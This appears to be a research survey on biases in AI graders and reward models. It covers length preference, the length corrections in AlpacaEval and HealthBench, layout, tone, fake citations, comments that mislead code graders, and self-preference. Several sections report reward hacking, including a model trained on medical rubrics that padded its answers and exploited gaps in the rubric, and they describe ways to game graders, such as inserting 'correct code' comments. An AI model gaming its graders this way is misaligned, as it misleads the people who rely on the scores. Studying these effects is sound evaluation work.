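An answer can grow longer through expansion, which adds content that a criterion may reward, such as advice to consult the prescriber, or through padding, which adds words that no criterion covers. Only a gain from padding shows that a grader relied on an irrelevant feature. Many published figures on length combine the effects of both.

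### Early evidence of a preference for length

Researchers first noticed the bias toward longer answers in pairwise comparison, where Zheng and colleagues reported it in 2023. Reward models had it too, which *Penalizing Length* (2025) attributes to the human preferences that developers train them on. The effect was so strong that rewarding length alone could reproduce much of the improvement that language models gained from training with reward models.

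Later tests measured the effects of padding and completeness separately. In *Judging the Judges*, two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured padded answers over the originals, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the originals, at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all four graders chose it at least 88% of the time, so the three that favoured padding could still recognise content.

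Some graders are biased toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, where length has no bearing on which solution is right. Four of the models did better when the correct solution was short. One of these four was right 81.2% of the time with short correct solutions and 56.2% with long ones. The fifth, built on an older type of model called DeBERTa, showed the opposite bias. It picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the longer one and 49.5% when it was the shorter one.

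Human markers are not a neutral standard either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that in one comparison, essay length correlated with Llama-3.1-70B's holistic scores at 0.47, clearly less than it did with human raters' scores. On another set of essays, a model's scores followed length somewhat more closely than the human scores did. Neither result shows that models or humans rewarded padding, because better writers often have more to say.

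### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

The AlpacaEval benchmark compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo grader gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a prompt could change a model's win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own answers is 50%. That rose to 64.3% when they told the model to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

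They then estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length, by fitting a logistic regression to the grader's preferences. For tested model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*:

P(*m* wins) = logistic[(*θₘ* − *θ_b*) + *φ* × tanh(*Δ*/*σ*) + (*ψₘ* − *ψ_b*) × *γₓ*]

The logistic function converts any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. Inside the brackets are three terms:

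- **Model:** *θₘ* − *θ_b* is the general difference in quality between the two models, as the grader sees it.
- **Length:** *Δ* is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens out, so that an extra page matters less when the answer is already much longer. The coefficient *φ* shows how strongly this model's wins go with length.
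- **Instruction:** *γₓ* reflects how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψₘ* − *ψ_b* shows how much that difficulty affects the comparison between these two models.

For the corrected win rate, they set *Δ* to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over *x* of logistic[(*θₘ* − *θ_b*) + (*ψₘ* − *ψ_b*) × *γₓ*]

Suppose the model term is −0.4, *φ* is 1, the tested answer is one standard deviation longer, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the total is 0.36 and the probability of winning is 59%. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the probability is 40%.

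With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. On the leaderboard, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while a version of Mistral that averaged 2,616 characters fell eight.

### Does the correction remove real merit?

This regression can also attribute to length some of the score an answer earned by being more complete, and the correction then removes that part of the score. According to a 2024 analysis described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. The alternative from that analysis, AdapAlpaca, matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer under test, so the grader compares answers of similar length from the start.

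Human votes are the best evidence that the length correction did not mostly remove merit that people value. If it had, AlpacaEval's ranking should have become less correlated with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

This evidence is decent but not conclusive. The comparison covered only 38 models, the improvement had a *p*-value of 0.07, and people who vote on the site may favour surface features themselves. The evidence also concerns the ranking of models, not verdicts on individual answers. The correction is defensible for a leaderboard but would be a poor way to mark one pupil's essay. Dubois and colleagues call the equal-length comparison a simplifying assumption.

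The correction also creates a new way to cheat. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong ones of about the baseline's length, the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of *φ* reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that ordinary instructions about length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%, although some of that variation may reflect real changes in quality.

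### Padding under yes-or-no criteria

AlpacaEval's grader is allowed to consider length because it picks the better answer overall, but a grader applying a yes-or-no criterion about the dose is not.

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (*RubricRobustness*, a workshop paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference) tested graders on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general requests from real users. They damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random or adding irrelevant ones. Reversed sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in a 0-to-1 score as the share of altered sentences goes from none to all, reversing a tenth of the sentences lowers the score by roughly 0.04 on HealthBench and 0.06 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Often the score fell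 by 25% only after they affected more than 35% of sentences.

The researchers regard this as a weakness. A lay summary of *RubricRobustness* argues that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever someone damages an answer. That is right for reversed sentences, because "do not add a thiazide" no longer meets criterion 1. But if someone fills half of the blood-pressure answer with gardening tips, it still names a suitable drug class, gives the right dose and fails to mention the prescriber, so a grader that returns yes, yes, no is following its rubric. Under the legal test, it would be wrong to change any of those verdicts because of the gardening tips.

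A rubric with no criterion against verbosity may be bad for judging advice to patients, but its author has to fix that. The grader shouldn't compensate by failing a wordy answer on the criterion about dose.

Scores may have fallen because the off-topic text properly failed HealthBench's criteria on communication quality. The filler might also have distracted the grader from a dose that was still in the answer, which would be an error. Looking only at accuracy criteria would help separate these explanations.

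The additions lowered scores on average, so these results don't suggest that padding earned points. But off-topic text is an easy test. Filler about blood pressure could more easily earn undeserved points because it resembles the content the criteria require.

*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between length and score on HealthBench (at most 0.08 in either direction). However, average lengths in its main comparison ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters. The longer answers may also have been worse, which would hide any benefit from length.

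### Length penalties in health benchmarks

OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and that needlessly long ones can be less useful to patients and clinicians. Neither reason assumes that the grader makes mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100:

adjusted score = raw score − *p* × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

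The penalty *p* is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for the difficult questions in HealthBench Hard and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use. It is only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, perhaps because models already score about 95 there and longer answers can raise their scores only slightly. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters receives a bonus.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the Korean company NAVER that had the highest raw score on HealthBench Hard among the models its developers compared. After adjustment it fell well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own results on the main benchmark contain a smaller reversal:

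| Benchmark and model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard: KMed-31B | about 4,100 | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| HealthBench Hard: GPT-5.6 Sol | about 1,700 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench: GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench: GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The formula deducts the same amount for 500 characters of filler as for 500 characters of necessary warnings. In effect, it adds a length criterion after the grader has finished. A benchmark's author may reasonably do this, as a legislature may add a factor to a statute, but KMed-31B's large drop in score is not evidence that a grader wrongly passed its answers.

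The penalty is also small compared with the value of a criterion. Adding 70 characters of advice to consult the prescriber would lower the blood-pressure answer's score by about half a point at the HealthBench Hard rate, while meeting criterion 3 would add 20 points. Developers therefore have less reason to pad answers but still have good reason to add material that meets a criterion. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models that answers clinical questions. On HealthBench Professional, its answers averaged a raw score of 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. The developers told the system to cut filler but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

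Very short answers are a problem for the formula, as they were for AlpacaEval. A blank answer with a raw score of zero would receive 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, close to the 18.5 that Gemma-4-31B-IT, NAVER's starting model, earned with real answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also adjusts for length, but it partly avoids this problem by keeping any response with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

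### Models trained on rubric scores write more

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. The model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics gave the model an incentive to write more. About 90% of their weight was for including content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same question at different stages of training, longer ones met more of the content criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relationship with the correctness and avoidance criteria.

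This looks more like added substance than padding. A grader biased toward length would probably have passed longer answers more often on both kinds of criterion. This isn't proof, because longer answers also contained more false claims, and a lenient grader could have missed some of them.

Three stronger graders, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the model had exploited gaps in the rubric as well as the grader's errors. However, their comparison without a rubric was not neutral about length, because they asked graders about conciseness and told them to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several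 mistakes.

When GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, supplied the training scores, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger graders rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In most of the false passes, the answer met the criterion only partly, implied a claim without stating it, or contained text on roughly the right topic. Length may have encouraged such errors, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

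*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether longer answers explained why a small Qwen model did worse on some criteria after training on medical rubrics. After training, the model wrote four times as much. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting its answers by 42% did not restore the lower score, which suggests that length was not the main cause of the drop.

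The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the main decision by collecting easier points. They tested this by editing 300 answers from the untrained model. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the training reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than an ordinary paraphrase changed it. In one case, a user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text, so it was proper to penalize the reply's length.

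One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. When each group also included a disqualifying fault, such as delaying urgent care, the trained model scored 36.8 on the physician criteria and 35.0 on HealthBench. Both scores were higher than with ordinary rubric training, but the physician score was still well below the untrained model's.

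NAVER's developers trained one version of their model with a separate verdict on each criterion, and another with a single score that the grader gave after reading the whole rubric. Separate verdicts produced answers about twice as long and a higher raw score on HealthBench Hard (56.2 against 50.5), but a much lower score after the length adjustment (3.8 against 31.9). The developers chose the single score. They suggest that a grader stops raising it once further details no longer change the overall impression, whereas separate criteria keep rewarding each addition. Yes-or-no criteria may therefore make a grader less likely to reward length for its own sake, but training a model with them may lead it to write longer answers.

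## Do formatting, tone or claimed authority change the verdict?

Bullet points, a confident tone and a line saying that a cardiologist wrote the answer have no bearing on the three blood-pressure criteria, but other criteria would make such features relevant:

| Type of feature | Examples | A criterion that would make it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Headings, bullet points, blank lines | "Sets out the dosing steps as a numbered list" |
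| Manner | Confidence, flattery, jargon | "Uses words a patient would understand" |
| Attached claims | A citation, a stated author, a date | "Cites a current guideline" |

Attached claims are the hardest to classify because they may be evidence. A guideline that recommends 12.5 mg gives the grader a good reason to pass criterion 2 if the guideline is real but not if it is invented, and a grader that cannot look it up may be unable to tell which.

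### Comments that change the grade of a program

Computer code provides the clearest test, because running a program helps show whether it works, and the computer ignores comments. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). For each problem, they picked one working solution and one that gave wrong answers, and removed all the comments. They then made six kinds of change that don't affect what a program does.

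The prompt gave the grader a single criterion, whether the code correctly performs the task, and asked for reasoning before the verdict. The paper first appeared in May 2025, so its graders are well behind current ones. The table converts the reported accuracy of two of them on Python into the share of programs they passed. The first row gives percentages and the others give changes in percentage points:

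| Change to the program | GPT-4o, working code | GPT-4o, faulty code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment: "correct code" | +7.5 | +12.1 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | −5.1 | −7.9 | −11.0 | −6.1 |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | −24.2 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
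| Random 24-letter variable names | +2.6 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| A function that is never used | −7.0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

The comment "correct code" raised GPT-4o's rate of false passes from 36.9% to 49.0%. Llama-3.1-70B's rate of false passes rose from 16.5% to 41.9%, but the share of working Python programs it passed also rose, from only 49.0% to 83.3%. Its average accuracy across working and faulty programs therefore went up from about 66% to 71%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might think the comment had improved the grader.

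Claimed expertise had little effect on these two graders. A change of 2.3 points is about five programs out of 200. The beginner comments had a larger effect, but many of them also warned that the code might contain mistakes, so the effect may not be due to the author's status alone.

The effect of the variable names is odd, because random letters as names should make a program harder for a person to follow. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false passes on Python from 36.5% to 53.4%. The eight functions also made the programs more than five times as long, so the added length may explain the increase.

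Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust, because misleading comments moved GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. This comparison is biased against larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, passed only 12% of working Python programs before any comments were added, so a comment could lower that figure by at most 12 points.

Cues also affect graders that compare two pieces of code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added cues to the grader's prompt without changing the code. Several cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. A GPT-based grader's accuracy fell most, from 77.46% to 62.51%, when a distracting detail accompanied a comparison of software tests.

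### Layout

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed only the blank lines, the spaces within lines or the indentation of school essays. They then had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick score the essays from 1 to 6. On average, the scores matched the expected ones 35% of the time after changes to blank lines, 52.5% after changes to spaces within lines and 40% after changes to indentation.

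The essay results don't support the researchers' conclusion that formatting disrupts graders more than changes in wording do. The graders matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unchanged copies. They did better on essays with altered spacing, and better still on paraphrased ones (60%). Each test used ten essays, so a single essay could move a grader's result by ten percentage points. There is weak evidence of a real formatting effect on HarmBench, where the grader decides whether a response is harmful. The match rate there was 68% for unchanged copies and between 50% and 62% after the layout changes, but this test also used very few items.

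The evidence on Markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and lists, is stronger. *Judging the Judges* (April 2026) compared Markdown answers with plain prose that had the same content, so the expected verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders of presentation. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but 0.10 for GPT-4o.

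The graders were choosing the better answer overall, so they were allowed to consider layout. But a comparison with people suggests that most of the graders gave it more weight than human readers do. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73–97% for the other four graders. With so few human judgements, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%.

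A layout bias score also depends on the answers used to measure it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) cautions that the measured preference for a single bullet point varies with the length of the text it is attached to.

### Manner

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewrite method described earlier to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. In the flattery pairs, the question expressed an opinion and one answer agreed with it effusively. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

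The graders also chose vague answers more often than people did, but vagueness affects content as well as style. In the paper's example, the specific answer says exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says it "supports health". A grader that prefers the vague answer has overlooked missing content, as the minister did in *Peko-Wallsend*.

Those graders had no rubric. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), graders including Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored research ideas on five criteria: novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The researchers took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a model rewrite them in styles such as grand, overconfident and hyped. Across the four general-purpose graders, scores for a restyled idea differed from scores for a plain paraphrase by an average of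 0.566 points.

Clarity scores shifted most, by 1.185 points. That may be correct grading, because style affects how clear a text is. The 0.702-point shift in feasibility scores is harder to defend, because describing an experiment more confidently does not make it easier to carry out.

Both figures probably overstate the effect. They ignore the direction of each change, so rerun noise adds to them. Human checkers also found that 7.5% of a sample of rewrites meant to change only style had altered the scientific substance, as had 12.5% of the most heavily hyped ones. Still, the effect was large enough to matter for selection. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed the membership of the top 30 by 15.9%.

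Emotional language had a large effect on older graders. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote answers to maths and science questions in an emotional tone. GPT-4o changed its choice between two answers in 30.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when it judged the same pair again unchanged. The figures for Claude 3.5 were 34.0% and 0.1%. The graders generally preferred the unemotional version, and penalised a fearful tone more than a cheerful one. Some of this is reasonable in an overall comparison. One sample rewrite says that the relative size of two decimals "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality", which is a poor way to explain arithmetic, but that wording would be no reason to fail the answer on a criterion about whether the arithmetic is right.

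### Citations, experts and dates

Ye and colleagues also added invented citations to one answer in each pair. They reported how often verdicts stayed the same, and subtracting from 100% gives the flip rates:

| Grader | Flips with a fake citation | Flips on regrading | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 |
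| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 |

Almost all of GPT-4-Turbo's flips could be noise, but without the noise column it would look about as easy to influence as Claude 3.5. The differences are approximate because the citation test used only 150 pairs. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses.

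A label alone can have a similar effect. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports an experiment in which one answer was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown". Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points when the labels were "human" and "unknown". *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that graders favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. A date doesn't affect whether a sum is correct, but it matters to a criterion about current medical guidance.

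*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested models assessing factual claims without a rubric and found that adding a citation increased errors in every model. The effect was strongest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, so citations do not simply make models more likely to accept claims. The models may have detected the bad citation and wrongly rejected the claim along with it.

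The most recent evidence concerns a relevant cue that graders were entitled to use. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026), graders including GPT-5.5 looked for documents that relied on outdated internet standards. Some documents came with a possibly incomplete record of whether a standard was still in force. With the record attached, graders missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. They appear to have given the record more weight than what the texts showed.

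Graders went back to catching faults when they were warned that the record might omit replacements. GPT-5.5 changed 15 verdicts in one version of the test and 14 in another, all towards catching a fault. But graders also repeated the false alarms they had raised from the texts alone, even though the record was correct in those cases. The warning seems to have made them disregard the record, when they should have weighed it against the texts.

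### People respond to style too

In August 2024 the researchers behind Chatbot Arena introduced style control, a statistical correction for the effect of presentation on its users' votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it as an extension of the logistic regression behind the leaderboard:

P(*A* wins) = logistic[(*β_A* − *β_B*) + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄]

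The *β* terms are the strengths of the two models. The *z* terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each *γ* shows how strongly that difference goes with winning. For length:

*z* = (length of *A* − length of *B*) ÷ (length of *A* + length of *B*)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) count for more between short answers than between long ones. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

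Style control ranks models by the *β* terms alone, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval sets its length term to zero. But AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while style control uses the same *γ* values for all models.

With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than any of the Markdown features. The researchers acknowledge that this regression, like the one for length, may attribute some real quality to style.

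A later version, described in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), added emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, which made a harsh tone part of the task and therefore relevant.

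These voters liked expressive answers, while the 2024 graders preferred unemotional ones. The questions were very different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that graders simply copy human taste.

Measuring agreement between AI graders and people will not reveal a preference they share. If both passed a neatly bulleted answer with the wrong dose, they would agree perfectly despite the error. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that compared a list with prose, mostly because both preferred the list. The models may have learned this preference from people. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers used a list, human annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time.

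### Do instructions, reasoning or narrower criteria help?

Telling a grader to watch for style does not reliably reduce style's effect on its scores. When Ji and colleagues asked graders to consider the influence of style before scoring, the average shift was 0.581 points, slightly more than the 0.566 without the instruction. The effect varied by grader. With no background literature in the prompt, the instruction reduced the shift from 0.487 to 0.257 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but increased it from 0.308 to 0.484 for Qwen3.5-27B. A small model trained to identify the style of each idea and pass that information to the grader reduced the average shift to 0.501.

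Reasoning before the verdict somewhat reduces the effect of layout. In *Judging the Judges*, reasoning first lowered the Markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the code graders already reasoned first, and comments still changed their verdicts.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for the Python problems and work through them before grading. The "correct code" comment then added 6.7 points to its false passes instead of 11.7, and misleading comments lowered the pass rate of working programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.9. However, accuracy on programs without comments fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The grader only predicted what the tests would produce, and running them would remove the influence of comments.

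The evidence on narrower criteria is less direct, because none of these studies graded the same edited answers under both a broad question and a narrow criterion. *Judging the Judges* comes closest, using a prompt that combined reasoning with scores on five broad criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. With that prompt, the Markdown score fell slightly to 0.35 for Llama 3.3-70B but rose to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.

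The code study shows that a single explicit criterion is not enough to stop irrelevant cues from swaying a grader. Whether a program is correct can be hard to tell by reading it, and GPT-4o passed more than a third of the faulty Python programs even without comments. A grader that cannot work out the answer is probably more easily swayed by a cue. If so, comments and layout should matter less for a criterion like "states a dose of 12.5 mg", which a grader can check by finding the words.

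Retraining has mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the training overcorrected.

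A simpler option is to remove the feature before grading. *Judging the Judges* recommends putting all answers into the same format, and a developer can delete the comments from code before asking the grader whether it works. The grader still needs the original version for any criterion about layout or comments.

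## Do graders favour their own writing?

English law is stricter about officials who have a stake in the outcome than about officials who take irrelevant things into account. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. Owning the shares was enough, even though nobody suggested that they had influenced him. Someone who complains of an irrelevant consideration, however, has to show that the official relied on it.

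When a model grades its own answers, the company that built it may gain from a high score, which is a reason to choose another grader even without proof of bias. An auditor can still test whether authorship changes verdicts. Authorship is irrelevant under almost any rubric because criteria describe what a text contains or does. For example, a starting dose of 12.5 mg is right or wrong whoever wrote it. The exceptions are criteria about authorship itself, such as a rule that pupils must write their coursework unaided.

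### What high marks for one's own work can show

A grader may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, and it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers.

A grader may also be lenient or strict with everyone. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, but it ranked them 2.2 places higher. It probably marks all the models strictly, but itself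 a little less strictly.

Ignoring the quality of the answers can exaggerate one grader's bias and hide another's. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Models graded answers from other models inside and outside their own family, but never their own answers. When the researchers compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so the researchers then compared different graders' verdicts on the same family's answers. By this measure, both Qwen and Yi had a bias of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

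Ansari and colleagues also keep the answer fixed and change the grader:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own author

On average, graders ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other graders did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This shows that graders disagree about their own answers, but it doesn't show which verdict is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol might have seen merits that the other seven missed, and physicians had not finished checking the answers. A model is also likely to write the kind of answer that it would rate highly from anyone. A researcher needs to know the correct verdict before calling a preference undeserved.

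### False passes on a grader's own answers

Pombal and colleagues used two benchmarks for which a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as using no commas. They also took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and treated each of the 5,685 tests as a criterion. Twelve models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) wrote answers, then judged whether their own and one another's answers met each criterion.

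Their measure compares false-pass rates. A grader's false-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that it marks as met:

ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own answers ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

Unrelated models are those outside the grader's family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however strict or lenient the grader is.

Suppose a grader checks answers from three models, including itself, against 500 criteria each. Its own answers fail 20 criteria, and it wrongly passes six of those (30%). The two unrelated models fail 100 criteria each, and it wrongly passes eight for one model and 12 for the other (10% on average). The ratio of 30% to 10% is 3. If the grader makes no other mistakes, 1,474 of its 1,500 verdicts are right (98%). A very accurate grader can therefore have a large ratio, because the ratio is calculated only from criteria that the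 answers failed.

The results for five of the graders on LiveCodeBench show how much the ratios varied:

| Grader | False passes on its own failed tests | Own false-pass rate | Rate for unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 115 of 578 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 253 of 853 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,300 of 2,905 | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
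| Qwen3-235B | 60 of 953 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 had the largest ratio, 20, although it was also the most accurate of the 12 graders, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own code failed only about 6% of the tests, so the 128 false passes amount to about 2% of its verdicts on its own work. The ratio was still high because GPT-5 made very few mistakes with unrelated models' code.

The ratio is a poor guide to how much undeserved credit a model gives itself. If GPT-5 had passed its own failures at the same rate as those of unrelated models, it would have passed about six, so it gave itself about 122 extra passes. By the same calculation, Llama 4 Scout gave itself about 330 extra passes, even though its ratio was close to 1.

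On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so: 1.08 for Gemma 3 27B and 1.30 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 rests on seven false passes. Gemma's bigger problem was general leniency. It passed 94 of the 99 instructions that its own answers had broken, and 88% of those that unrelated models had broken.

HealthBench has no program to supply the correct verdict, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders, one from each family. A false pass therefore means only that a grader passed something the majority failed. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it gave its own answers a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, relative to its treatment of other models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave itself the largest bonus, 10.9 points.

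Whether a grader's bonus to its own writing changes its rank depends on the gaps between models. The panel scored Gemma 3 4B six points below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemma scored itself about 12 points above Sonnet, partly because it also marked Sonnet down. GPT-5's bonus did not change its rank because the panel had already scored it eight points above the next model.

Some graders were harsher on their own answers. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio on HealthBench was 0.71 and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.90. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same split in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, which tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two separate AI graders had scored nearly equally. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them.

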